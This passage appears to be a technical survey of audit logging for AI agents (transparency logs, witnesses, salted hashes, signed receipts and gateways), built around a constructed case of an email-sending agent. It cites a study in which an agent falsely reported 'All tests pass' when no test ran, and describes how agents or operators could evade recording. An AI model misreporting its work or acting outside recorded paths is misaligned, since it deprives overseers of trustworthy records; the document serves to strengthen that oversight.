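5. A customer who has both public keys can later check the statement and the receipt offline.

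The transparency service keeps the log, so it could show two versions of it, as any log operator could. In RFC 9943, Birkholz and colleagues require every service to maintain a single history but leave the method to each service, with trusted hardware, consensus protocols and cryptographic evidence as options. They allow for the possibility that a service is compromised. SCITT's proofs help others expose a service that shows conflicting histories, but do not prevent it from doing so. The RFC therefore does not support Emirdag's claim that SCITT "guarantees" that two verifiers cannot see different versions of the same chain.

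SCITT alone therefore does not rule out split views. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* presents outside witnesses as the way to ensure that everyone sees the same log. A SCITT service could use them, but RFC 9943 doesn't require it to.

Emirdag is more careful in the security section than in the introduction. There, Emirdag assumes that the custodian, who runs the transparency service, is honest and independent of the operator, and acknowledges that if they colluded, they could fabricate, suppress or change evidence without being detected by anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts.

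The design does make it hard for either of them to cheat alone. The operator signs each record together with its sequence number and the previous record's hash:

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time of action ‖ agent's identifier)

The symbol ‖ means joining values end to end. A dishonest custodian can hide the latest records, but it cannot forge the operator's signature or remove a record from the middle. If a dishonest operator signs two versions of record 6, an honest custodian will refuse the second. The operator and custodian would therefore have to collude to create a split view with two versions of one record. If a log witness were added, it would also have to collude.

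Emirdag requires one record for each "material action", which includes moving money, changing a contract, using regulated data, deciding something that affects a person's rights, or committing an outside system to something hard to undo. Email tx-19 would probably qualify on the last ground. Its record could list the run's three tool calls, with hashes of the inputs and outputs. The custodian must reject a record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its capture time, but the operator supplies that time, so the limit works only if the operator reports it accurately.

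A receipt's chain hash is weaker in one respect than a Merkle inclusion proof, although Emirdag says the two give the same guarantee. The chain hash fixes everything before a record but does not connect the record to any later state of the log, so a verifier has to work through the later links to confirm that the record is still there.

The conversation draft by Birkholz and colleagues mainly defines a file format that puts a whole session in one signed envelope. A signature cannot meet the draft's first stated goal, which is to assure that the recorded conversation is the one that actually occurred, because a harness can sign a false account as easily as a true one. The draft therefore draws on two other IETF architectures, remote attestation for evidence about the system that made the recording and SCITT for making the record auditable afterwards. Both would operate outside the format,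 and neither specifies who should hold the signing key.

### Designs in which the outside party is optional

In COGITATOR, the software hashes six files that describe a run, lists the hashes in a manifest, and hashes the manifest to produce a "witness root". Anyone with the files can recompute the root, including an operator who has edited them, so a verifier can use it to detect an edit only if they received the original root from elsewhere before the edit. The draft recommends registering the root with a SCITT service after the run but does not require it.

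COGITATOR's records do have the advantage that they must include tool calls that a policy blocked, so a reader can see what the agent attempted. COGITATOR also requires a replayed run to produce exactly the same root, which looks hard to meet because the hashed files include the run's start and finish times, so a replay can match only if it copies the old times. DevGurav rejected the root as a test of replay in *hark*, which instead compares a digest of the agent's actions after removing incidental differences.

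Clifford's Testimony Record focuses more on reasons. A system writes down each belief, the evidence for it and any belief that contradicts it. For a risky action, the record must include who approved it and how the system identified that person. In Zhao's second case, where the user used a chat window to confirm an email to the press, such an entry would at least commit the firm to a specific claim about who had approved what.

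A record can reach the highest of the format's four levels, "Verifiable", with a hash chain that the operator computed alone, or even with an unproved statement that a replay would give the same result. Clifford therefore advises readers to check the integrity scheme as well as the level. The draft also separates what a reader can check from the record, such as whether a digest is correct, from claims the reader must take on trust, such as whether an approver had logged in.

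Clifford names signatures and external anchors as two schemes that put evidence beyond the operator's control. A signature does this only if someone other than the operator holds the key. As DevGurav puts it, "an operator-signed hash chain proves nothing against the operator". Clifford also points out that even when a timestamp is genuine, the operator may have made a second, different record and thrown it away.

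### halo-record and hark

Kuan's halo-record is a small Python package that runs inside the agent's program. It writes one line per action and chains the lines with hashes. The operator can periodically send a witness the number of records and the latest hash.

The witness can't tell from these two values whether the new chain extends the old one, so it only stores them. A verifier who later receives the whole chain can recompute the hash at the stored position and compare it with the stored hash. This makes the witness closer to a timestamp service than to a C2SP witness, which checks that a log extends its earlier version before signing.

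An operator who holds a chain can edit it and then seal it again, so Kuan's claim in *halo-record* that such a chain proves integrity is too strong. When a commenter raised this problem on brian_kuan's *Show HN* post about the tool on Hacker News, Kuan agreed that the protection comes from publishing the hashes on a schedule. Kuan's claim that a witness is needed to prove completeness is also too strong, because a witness can reveal that records disappeared after it stored their count but cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded.

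The same commenter argued that a customer who receives the hashes promptly does not need a paid third party. This is a fair point if the customer only wants to check the vendor. It is weaker in a dispute, because the vendor can deny having sent a particular hash, and a court could not tell who was lying unless the vendor had signed it.

hark puts the recorder outside the agent. The agent runs in a sealed part of a Linux machine, and its only route to the network passes through a separate program that both enforces the rules and writes the record. An agent that has come under an attacker's influence can't switch the recorder off or edit its output. The operator still controls both, so hark can also submit a run's signed root to the public log of Sigstore, a project for signing software.

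The program reports this outside anchor on its own line. If there is none, the line reads "not anchored -- integrity only, no non-equivocation". DevGurav chose this over a single pass-or-fail result because a valid signature could otherwise hide the lack of outside evidence. Maintainer's "unanchored" and "unwitnessed" results and Clifford's two kinds of check serve much the same purpose.

An anchor shows that the root existed at a certain time and puts it where others can find it, but this does not quite provide the non-equivocation that the message implies. An operator could still run a task five times and anchor only the most flattering run, or anchor two versions and show different versions to different customers. A customer could discover the second version only by searching the public log for other entries from the same operator.

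In DevGurav's tests on a small cloud machine, hark verified a record of 100,000 events in 276 milliseconds, and the proof for a single event was 448 bytes.

### Why short entries need a salt

Most of these designs give outsiders hashes instead of text. A hash does not protect a value with few possibilities (a low-entropy value), because outsiders can test guesses against it, as they can with the email addresses in Valsorda's log.

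In Emirdag's draft, when an operator removes a sensitive value from a record, the record keeps the value's plain SHA-256 hash so that an authorised person can confirm the value later. Payment records must contain at least one such hash. In a 16-digit card number, the first six digits identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves about a billion possibilities if the issuer is known. By trying ten million hashes a second, the custodian, who should never see the number, could recover it in under two minutes.

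Merkle proofs can leak in the same way. To prove that the email was in the firm's log, the firm gave its customer the hash of the neighbouring entry, which held the name of the saved summary. If that entry contained only a file name and a time, the customer could try 10,000 likely names with each millisecond of the ten seconds before the email. Those 100 million guesses would take about ten seconds at the same speed.

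The remedy is to add a salt, a long random value r, before hashing the text x:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ x)

The firm publishes the hash c and keeps the salt r and the entry x. To reveal the entry, it gives the verifier both r and x, and the verifier recomputes c. If r has 128 random bits, an outsider would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each candidate text, which is not feasible. The firm cannot later claim a different entry, because it would need a different pair with the same hash. The salt should have a fixed length so that the firm cannot move the boundary between r and x.

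The firm must keep the salt secret until it reveals the entry, unlike websites, which often store password salts next to the hashes. Each value also needs a new salt. If the firm reused one, two emails to the same person would have the same recipient hash, and an outsider could see the repetition. A separate salt for each field also lets the firm reveal an email's recipient without making the attachment's name easy to guess.

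If the salt is lost, nobody can prove what the entry contained. Destroying it deliberately can be useful, because append-only records conflict with duties to erase personal data, as Clifford notes. If the firm destroys both the text and the salt, the hash stays in the log and the tree remains valid, but nobody can test guesses against the hash any more. Whether this counts as erasure in law is a separate question.

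Salting hides the contents, but Emirdag points out that anyone who can read the chain can still see the agent's identifier, the times and the sequence numbers, which show when and how often the agent acts. *halo-record* also hashes the arguments of each call, but Kuan's description of the method doesn't mention salting.

### Standing and actual use

Anyone can submit an individual Internet-Draft. The IETF does not endorse these drafts, and they expire after six months unless their authors renew them. RFC 9943 is the only document here that the IETF has approved.

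| Document | Latest version found | Standing in early December 2026 | Implementations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCITT architecture, Birkholz and colleagues | RFC 9943, June 2026 | IETF Proposed Standard | None listed in the RFC |
| Agent Record, Maintainer | 01, 12 August 2026 | Individual draft, runs to 13 February 2027 | The project's own |
| Execution profile, Emirdag | 00, April 2026 | Individual draft, expired 15 October 2026 | Reference code for the record format |
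| Conversation records, Birkholz and colleagues | 01, 31 August 2026 | Individual draft, still active | None found |
| *COGITATOR* | 00, 9 April 2026 | Individual draft, expired 11 October 2026 | One, in the Rust language |
| Testimony Record, Clifford | 01, 5 September 2026 | Individual draft, runs to 9 March 2027 | Only the author's own |

Other drafts use similar language for different things. xkumakichi's *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lets the caller add a second signature to a receipt, so the cosigner is a party to the call, not a log witness. *The Witnessed Execution Protocol* (Sergeev and Ikher, 2026) sets out rules for judging how much a piece of evidence supports but does not define a signature format. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) defines a receipt for the action and the recorded verdict, and expressly does not claim that the recorded inputs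 were true or complete.

Little deployment has been reported. The Agent Record's registry serves more than 600 agents and is witnessed every five minutes. The project's maintainer does not name the witnesses or say who runs them, and nobody outside the project had rebuilt the verifier from the specification by August. DevGurav reports anchoring one hark run in Sigstore's log and checking it from a second machine. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, offers the record format freely but keeps its custody system proprietary, according to Emirdag's *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (2026).

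Kuan told Help Net Security (*Halo-record*, 2026) that most adopters so far were engineers and security researchers trying out the tool. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness, now in early access. A Hacker News commenter wrote that the main difficulty was that "no big name is hosting a witness", and brian_kuan agreed that this was the gap.

None of the seven designs names an independent organisation that witnesses agent logs. The Agent Record could perhaps use existing witnesses. Its trees follow the same hashing rules as C2SP's, so the registry could also publish each root as a C2SP checkpoint and ask those witnesses to add the log to their lists.

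## What does a cosigned record leave unproved?

Suppose Zhao's firm finds three independent witnesses, and they cosign its agent's log every few seconds throughout March 2026. An auditor who receives the log could still ask four questions about it:

1. Has anyone changed the entries?
2. Were the entries true when the harness wrote them?
3. Does the log contain every relevant event?
4. Did the auditor receive all of it?

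Cosignatures can show only whether a record changed after it was cosigned. If the harness wrote the entry for email tx-19 at 10:02:14 and the first cosignature dates from 10:02:20, the operator had six seconds to edit it.

An unchanged entry can still be false. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports on their own work with the logs of the same sessions. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass." The relevant log has twelve read and execute actions, and every execute action is a text search through test files, so no test ran. Cosigning this record would have preserved both the false report and the actions that disprove it. A careful reader could find that contradiction, but not if the harness had invented a test result to match the report.

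An accurate record that a tool call was allowed doesn't prove that the call ran. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that allows or refuses each tool call and records its decision before answering. During injected faults, such as database crashes, the service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client set to refuse any call without a timely answer would not have run these calls, although the log lists them as allowed.

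Completeness is harder to check, because a line that nobody wrote leaves no gap in a hash chain, as Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. Entries can also go missing without any dishonesty. In one of Shaw's experiments, the database reported entries as saved before they had reached the disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still verified, because it had lost only its newest entries. A log witness could have exposed the loss only if it had already cosigned those entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

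### When can records settle a claim?

The firm tells customers that "a person approves every external email". Zhao first turns this into a claim that an auditor can check: all emails with attachments that went from the agent to outside addresses in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant that names the recipient and the attachment, and that a signed-in person approved before the agent sent the email. The auditor and the firm also agree in advance which records could settle the claim, who writes each one, and how to decide between three verdicts:

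- The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every email in scope, and each of those emails met the policy.
- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one email in scope broke the policy. If the breach is a missing grant, the log of grants must be complete for the relevant period.
- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

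Zhao then uses a simple model to prove what different records can support. In this model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.

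A "world" in this model is one possible history of the month, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. A rule that always returned "undecidable" would be sound but useless, so the proofs are about when a sound rule can return one of the other two answers.

They rest on what Zhao calls the same-records lemma. Suppose the claim is true in world w and false in world w′, but the rule receives the same records in both. It must then give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w′ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

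For example, in one world the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In another it also sends c, without a grant, and leaves c out of its log. The agent's log lists only a and b in both worlds, so nobody can tell from that log alone whether the claim is true.

The coverage corollary generalises the example. Suppose every world could gain another violating action without any change to the independent records that the rule uses. Then a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict would be wrong. If the claim is true, there is another world with the same records and one more violating action, which the audited party left out of its log. The claim is false in that world, so by the lemma the verdict must be "undecidable".

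The integrity corollary adds signatures, hash chains and independently held checkpoints of the audited party's entries. Under the same condition, these still cannot justify "supported". The omitted action changes none of the entries, so it changes no hash, root or signature. Log witnesses would receive the same checkpoints whether or not the action occurred, and could return the same cosignatures, no matter how many witnesses there were.

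Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it, which requires the auditor to rule out a violation anywhere in the month. The claim covers every email, so a single violation makes it false. If the records show that the agent sent an email in scope, and a complete log of grants contains no grant for it, the claim is false even if other emails are missing from the records.

The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is generous. Dai and colleagues test invented entries as well as missing ones. Both corollaries still hold without the assumption, since dropping it only adds possible worlds. However, an auditor could then no longer rely on the agent's own entry to establish that an email was sent, and would need the gateway's record too. Claims that work was done, such as running tests, would be weakened more, because the operator could support them with invented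 entries.

The verdict also depends on who is asking. When a customer is in a dispute with the whole firm, the firm is the audited party, and the gateway's log is one of the firm's own records. The coverage corollary then applies again unless someone outside the firm also recorded the emails.

### The March emails

Zhao applies the verdicts to a constructed case. The auditor begins with only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain and includes an approval step. This leaves the March claim undecidable, because a configuration does not record any emails. The auditor then uses the logs to reach a finding on each of four emails:

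| Email | Agent's log | Other logs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | The server has the user's approval, and the gateway has a matching delivery | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, no grant | The gateway has the delivery, and the server's complete log has no grant | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | No grant, and no identifier to match it with other logs | The firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable |
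| Fourth email | No entry | The gateway has a delivery from the agent's account, and the server has no grant | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 is enough to contradict the March claim. No surviving record contains a grant for tx-31, but the lost log may have, so Zhao would not report a breach. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log's format lacks even one field that a policy requires, nobody can decide from that log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

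The fourth email is the one missing from the firm's intact, signed log. The lack of a grant does not prove that the email violated P-7, because P-7 covers only emails the agent sent, and a person may have sent this one from the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could decide whether there was a violation.

Cosignatures every few seconds would let the auditor rule out a later deletion of the email's entry. They would not show whether a person sent the email or the agent sent it and the entry never reached the witnesses.

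The case also shows an incentive to log less. The agent's own entry helps to establish that tx-23 broke the policy, but the fourth email is undecidable because it has no entry. If the agent did send that email, the firm got a better finding by not logging it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record has no entry. A customer could address this in the contract, for example by counting every delivery without a matching log entry as a fault, whoever sent the email.

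Even without tx-23, the claim would need more evidence. The auditor would have to match every March delivery in the gateway's log with a grant, and would need good reason to believe that no external email could bypass the gateway.

### Actions outside every recorded path

The gateway could reveal the fourth email only because the email passed through it. If the agent had pasted the summary into a public web form over an unrecorded connection, no log would contain the action. Figuera acknowledges the same gap in *Notarized Agents*, where the services that an agent calls sign receipts. An agent that acts without calling any of those services leaves no receipt, so its owner cannot distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. Shaw quotes an Internet-Draft by K. Zhang, which states that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

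The most direct remedy is to block each action until it has been recorded. Keita and Homan say that a record is complete by construction when no path through the software lets an action take effect before its entry is committed. Telling the agent to log its own actions does not meet this condition, because a bug or a compromised operator could skip the entry.

Shaw's service follows a similar rule and does not answer if it cannot save its decision first. In 70 runs, most with injected faults, the log contained every decision that a client received. But writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and on the test laptop one customer's log could sustain only about 58 decisions per second. Shaw also assumes that every call goes through the service.

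Numbering entries can reveal when one is missing. In *HANSARD* (2026), observers outside the agents number the entries on each channel they watch, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If entry 43 follows entry 41, a verifier knows that entry 42 is missing. The operator must not assign the numbers, because it could leave out an action and number the rest without a gap. Actions on unwatched channels get no number, so numbering can't reveal that they are missing from the record.

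Theodoro tested how much this matters by simulating losses from real agents' logs. The test used a counter at a gateway to estimate the total number of actions, giving a range that should contain the true number 95% of the time. When the logs lost records at random, the range contained the true number in 94.4% of trials. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, that figure fell to 0.2%.

Where no single counter covers everything, several incomplete logs can sometimes give an estimate. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If one log contains n₁ actions, another contains n₂, and m actions appear in both, the estimated total is

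N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the agent's log has 80 actions, the gateway's has 90, and 72 appear in both. The estimated total is 80 × 90 / 72 = 100 actions. The two logs together contain 98 different actions, so about two are missing from both. This estimate is valid only if an action missing from one log is no more likely than other actions to be missing from the other.

Theodoro also tried a version of this method on a live system whose logging components repeatedly crashed and restarted. The method's 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. The method depended on a record of the final state of the system that the agents had changed. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

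This method suits accidental losses much better than deliberate ones. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final-state record could not show. The range then contained the true number in only 18.7% of trials, and the output included no warning. An operator who hides particular actions could cause this kind of loss. Even with an estimate that two actions are missing, an auditor would not know what they were, so the estimate cannot support the March claim.

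*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) instead trains a statistical model on normal agent activity and raises an alert when a sequence of events becomes too unlikely. It detected 92.3% of omissions. The misses came mainly from retries and fallbacks absent from the model's training data. This is a significant weakness because agents under investigation may well have behaved in unfamiliar ways.

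Figuera suggests heartbeats, which are receipts that selected services would issue every few seconds or minutes, whether or not the agent had called them. A missing receipt would then suggest that someone was suppressing receipts. At one heartbeat every 30 seconds, ten services would produce 28,800 receipts a day, or about 13 MB at Figuera's receipt size of 467 bytes. Checking them would take roughly nine seconds of processor time. The harder problem is that an operator can block the heartbeats and blame the network, so Figuera proposes also sending them directly to the owner. Even then, heartbeats show only that the channel works, and they would continue as normal while the agent used the web form.

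### Valid entries that the log withholds

Even when a log is complete, its server can return only some of the entries a verifier asks for. Inclusion proofs don't reveal the omission, because they show that a receipt is in the log but not that there are no others like it. In Figuera's example, an owner asks a log for all of one agent's receipts, and the server returns ten of the twenty. Each of the ten has a valid signature and a valid inclusion proof under a cosigned checkpoint, so every check passes.

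This can happen even if the log's operator is honest. The search index may be incomplete, or may not cover the field the owner is searching. The owner may also be searching one log when the other receipts are in a different one.

A cosigned checkpoint does help a verifier who asks for every entry. If the checkpoint for the firm's email run gives a size of eight, the firm cannot pass off seven entries as the whole log, because those seven will not produce the cosigned root. Figuera's proposal to scan the whole log works the same way on a larger scale. The owner downloads every entry, rebuilds the root and picks out the relevant receipts.

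A scan defeats withholding by the log if the checkpoint is recent. The main burden is the download, since a log of 20 million receipts would take up about 9.3 GB. The owner needs to verify and decrypt only its own receipts, and Figuera estimates that verifying 100,000 takes about 32 seconds of processor time.

Scanning works for these receipts because each has an unencrypted reference to the agent's permission. If a log contained only salted hashes, a customer could confirm the number of entries but could not tell which ones concerned its own emails. The firm would have to reveal the other entries or let a trusted auditor read them.

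The log's operator could instead sign each search result, with a statement that these are all the matching receipts among the first N entries. This spares the owner the large download, but requires the operator to maintain a reliable index. The operator could still give a false answer, but the signature would let the owner prove it false if an eleventh receipt from those N entries turned up elsewhere. Figuera's first version does not include signed search results, but a later one may.

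A third option is to send receipts to several independent logs and search all of them. One dishonest log could then hide a receipt only if every other log that received it hid it too. In Figuera's format each receipt names its log, so a service has to encrypt and sign a separate receipt for each log, which takes only about 0.45 milliseconds per receipt. The amount of storage and searching also grows with the number of logs, and more log operators can see how often an agent uses a service.

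None of these remedies helps if the verifier does not know that a log exists. The firm could keep one log for its careful agent and never mention another log. The customer would need an independent list of the firm's agents and their logs.

### What early commitment still buys

Cosigning can't force an operator to record an event, but it does make the operator decide early what to record. The agent sent tx-23 to the press address at about 15:40 on 6 March. Suppose a client complains about it on 20 March. With an ordinary log, the firm could read the complaint, check the gateway's log, and then delete the entry or add a grant number to it. If witnesses cosign the log every few seconds, the firm has to make that choice on 6 March, before anyone has complained.

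Most operators can't predict which entries will matter. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails and five later lead to disputes. An operator who leaves 100 entries out of the log at random has about a one in 100,000 chance of hiding all five. The omissions also create 100 gaps, any of which a recipient or mail provider could expose.

Inventing a harmless entry is risky for the same reason. Once witnesses have cosigned it, the operator can't change it to fit evidence that appears later, such as the recipient's copy of the email. The operator can still add a missing entry on 20 March, but the cosignatures will show that it was late. Figuera relies on the same effect when someone steals a service's signing key. The thief can write any date into a receipt but can't backdate its log entry, so owners judge the receipt by the log's date.

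Keita and Homan use early commitment to guard against researchers repeating an experiment and reporting only the best result. Their observer registers every run with an outside service as soon as the run ends, even if it failed or was interrupted. The final record shows how many runs there were and how many the researcher kept. One published record, for the training of a small language model, lists a single run, which the researcher kept. The method does not cover runs the researcher carried out without the observer.

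Cosigning helps less when an entry is obviously damaging from the start, because the operator could drop it before the next cosignature. Software could screen each entry and drop the worst ones. Longer intervals between cosignatures make this easier. In Shaw's tests, the latest checkpoint sometimes lagged several hundred events behind the log, and a dishonest operator could have deleted the newest of those events without detection. With cosignatures every few seconds, the operator would have to automate the screening, and an investigator might later find the program.

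## Can someone who saw the agent's actions sign for them?

A party that handled the agent's email, such as the service that received the call or a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through, could sign for the email itself, whereas a log witness cannot vouch for a record's contents. A sealed auditor program cannot observe the email, but it can read the firm's private records and sign its answers to questions about them.

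### The service that receives the call

In Figuera's Sello protocol, the services an agent calls sign receipts. The protocol is meant for cases where one party owns an agent and another runs it. Suppose the customer owns the document agent, the firm operates it, and an outside company provides the email service. The firm controls the agent's logs but not the key the email company uses to sign receipts.

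With each call, the agent presents an authorization token, a signed statement of what it may do. Sello adds the owner's public encryption key to the token, along with the addresses of the logs that should hold the receipts. When the agent sends tx-19, the mail provider takes these steps:

1. It checks the token issuer's signature.
2. It sends the email, or refuses to.
3. It writes the body of the receipt.
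4. It encrypts the body with the owner's key from the token.
5. It adds an unencrypted header and signs the whole with its own key.
6. It sends the receipt to one of the logs in the token, which returns an inclusion proof.

The receipt's body lists the agent, the type of action, the time and the result (success, error or denied). It also has SHA-256 hashes of the call's input and output, but not the email itself. To read the email, the customer needs a copy from elsewhere, such as the firm's run record. If the firm's entry names a different recipient from the one the provider received, the entry's hash will not match the receipt. The receipt is therefore mainly a check on the firm's record, and it works only if both parties hash the same fields in the same format.

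To read the receipts, the owner hashes the token, searches the logs for that hash, and checks each receipt that comes back:

1. The header must name the log that returned the receipt.
2. The inclusion proof must lead to a root that witnesses have cosigned.
3. A registry must list the service's signing key.
4. The service's signature must be valid.
5. The body must decrypt with the owner's private key, which also fails if anyone has changed the header.

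The owner's key is in the token because most services have no way to look up who owns an agent. If the agent supplied the key separately, a compromised agent could supply a different one. The issuer's signature prevents that substitution, but only if the issuer is honest. Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent and its operator, and omits the issuer's key from the list of keys that this attacker does not have.

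In Zhao's example, the firm runs its own authorization server. The firm could issue a token with its own encryption key, and the provider would then encrypt the receipt to the firm. The customer also would not know which token to search for. The customer, or someone it trusts, should therefore issue the tokens and keep a copy of each.

The registry also needs a trusted operator, because whoever signs it could list a false key under the mail provider's name. In the current version, the registry is a signed file that owners may cache for up to 24 hours, and Figuera calls it a placeholder.

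Encryption makes it harder to use receipts in a dispute. The service signs the encrypted body, so a customer who shows a receipt to a court must also reveal a key that opens it. An owner who loses the private key can no longer read any past receipts. Figuera suggests also encrypting receipts to a regulator's key, which would let the regulator read them without the owner's help.

The cryptography is fast. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.454 milliseconds and checking one took 0.281. The slowest 1% took more than about 1.5 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to check. A receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the email's length, because its body contains only hashes. Figuera used a mock log inside the test program, so these times don't include network delay.

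A real log would be slower. Figuera's reference log is Rekor, Sigstore's public log. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version takes a few seconds to respond because it adds entries in batches. The service can answer the agent first and send the receipt in the background so the agent would not have to wait, but a crash between those two steps could lose the receipt.

### When someone steals a service's key

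A thief with the mail provider's signing key can forge receipts until owners stop accepting that key. The provider adds the key to a revocation list with a time, and owners reject every receipt signed with it that a log accepted at or after that time. If the theft happens on 1 March and the provider notices on 10 March, listing 10 March leaves nine days of forgeries valid, while listing 1 March makes owners reject the genuine receipts from those nine days as well.

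Figuera treats the log's time as reliable, but Rekor only partly supports this. Rekor v1 still returns a time for each entry, but according to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, this time comes from Rekor's internal clock and the Merkle tree doesn't cover it, so Rekor could change it without detection.

Rekor v2 no longer returns a signed time, so users get timestamps from a separate authority. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes software that will not use v2 unless such an authority is available. Sigstore also removed the search index from v2 and support for COSE, the signed-data format that Sello uses. However, v2 is the version for which Sigstore announced built-in witnessing, so neither version offers everything Sello relies on.

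Sigstore is keeping v1 as the default for its public log "for the foreseeable future", so Sello can still get a log time there. A better solution would not depend on the log's clock, because the owner only needs proof that a receipt existed before the revocation time. A timestamp authority's signature over the receipt would provide that proof, as would a checkpoint that covers the receipt and that independent witnesses cosigned before the revocation time.

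### Dishonest services and visible metadata

A service can sign a false receipt for an email it never sent. Figuera assumes that at least one service is honest during the relevant period, and suggests looking for receipts from other services involved in the same action. This could work for a purchase, where both a shop and a payment company would have a record. It doesn't help with tx-19, because the agent called only one service to send it. Receipts from a service the firm itself runs, such as the file store that holds the documents, don't come from an outside party.

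A service could also sign a second receipt for an old event to make it look like two events. Each encryption uses new random values, so the two receipts would look different in the log. Sello's rule counts receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, action type, input hash and output hash, and the same time to the nearest second. The service supplies that time, so a dishonest one could get around the rule by changing it by a second. The rule would also merge two identical calls that the agent made within the same second.

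The log's readers cannot see the content of the email, but the header shows which service signed and the hash of the token. Together with the times of the entries, this reveals how often an agent uses each service. Anyone who holds the token can also hash it and search the log for matching receipts. If the agent presents the same token to a mail provider and a bank, the mail provider can find the bank's receipts this way.

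Figuera suggests private information retrieval, a method for searching a database without revealing the search to its operator. That would hide the owner's searches, but the mail provider could still search. Using a separate token for each service would prevent this.

The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Services have no particular reason to issue receipts for someone else's agent. Figuera compares Sello to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the location of lost tags in a form only the owner can read. Apple controls the software on all those phones, but no one company controls the services that agents call. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could pay only services that issue them, or those services could charge more.

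### A gateway between the agent and the services

A gateway avoids the adoption problem because the services do not have to change anything. It sits between the agent and everything the agent calls, and signs a record of what passes through. The record's value as evidence depends mostly on who runs the gateway. Waldrep's *Mediator Receipts* advises buyers to ask where the signing key is kept in relation to the agent. The key could be in the agent's own process, in a separate process that the same operator runs, or with an outside party.

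Signet, a set of open-source tools from Prismer-AI, can produce different evidence depending on how it is set up. In the simplest setup, the agent signs its own tool calls. Prismer-AI says this proves that the agent's key signed an intent to call a certain tool with certain parameters, but not that the tool ran.

Signet can also run as a proxy in front of a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The proxy signs each call and adds a second signature with a "server" key, which is temporary by default. The result looks like a receipt from two parties, although a single program run by the operator made both signatures.

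In a third arrangement, the tool server checks the agent's request and signs the response with its own key. This gives outside evidence if another organisation runs the server. However, Prismer-AI offers it for use "when you control both sides", in which case the second signature adds no outside party. Figuera's paper describes Signet's feature for signing by the receiver but gives Signet no credit for it. The paper also says Signet has no link to a public log. The latest version on the Signet package page is 0.10.0, and in September 2026 a directory of MCP servers listed the project as inactive.

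Waldrep's Pipelock is a more elaborate gateway. It scans the agent's traffic for leaked secrets and attacks, allows or blocks each request, and signs a receipt that records the decision and a hash of the policy it applied. In a test, version 3.7.0 handled a million requests at 333 per second without missing a receipt. By default, Pipelock guarantees receipts only for requests it blocks. An audit of the March emails would need receipts for allowed requests too, and the operator has to change a setting to require them.

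The agent cannot forge these receipts if the gateway runs under a separate user account or on a separate machine. If both run under the same account, Waldrep notes, the receipts are no better than ones the agent signs itself. Even with that separation, the operator holds the key, and Pipelock states that a receipt does not prove "that the operator is honest". Pipelock can also record checkpoints in Rekor, but checking them independently of the operator is "still being proven end to end". An independent outside signer was on Waldrep's roadmap but had not shipped.

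What a gateway can see also depends on its configuration. Most web traffic is encrypted, and unless the operator lets Pipelock decrypt it, the gateway may see little more than the destination. It can't see traffic that takes another route, but on Linux, Pipelock can confine the agent to a private network whose only exit is the gateway. This would help show whether the agent or a person sent the fourth email in Zhao's case, because a person using the same account from another computer would not go through the agent's gateway. The customer would still have to take the firm's word that the confinement was in place.

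*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) is an Internet-Draft for signed records of access decisions. Figuera notes that its reference implementation is also a proxy that signs on behalf of whoever runs it.

An outside signer that sees only the agent's account cannot confirm what the agent did. Witnessed, a service in beta, receives a claim signed by the agent, adds its own timestamp and signature, and stores the resulting receipt. A customer can be confident that the agent made the claim by that time. But if the claim is "I sent this email to the approved recipient," the countersignature does not show that the email went to that recipient.

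An outsider running the gateway would have both the independence that Pipelock lacks and the view of the traffic that Witnessed lacks. But to see the recipient and attachment of tx-19, the outsider would have to decrypt the agent's traffic, which might also contain passwords and confidential documents. The mail provider already has to handle the email, so it learns nothing new by signing a receipt, whereas the outsider would see the content of every call. Few firms would accept this for a document agent unless the gateway ran somewhere that the outsider could not look inside.

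### An auditor program in sealed hardware

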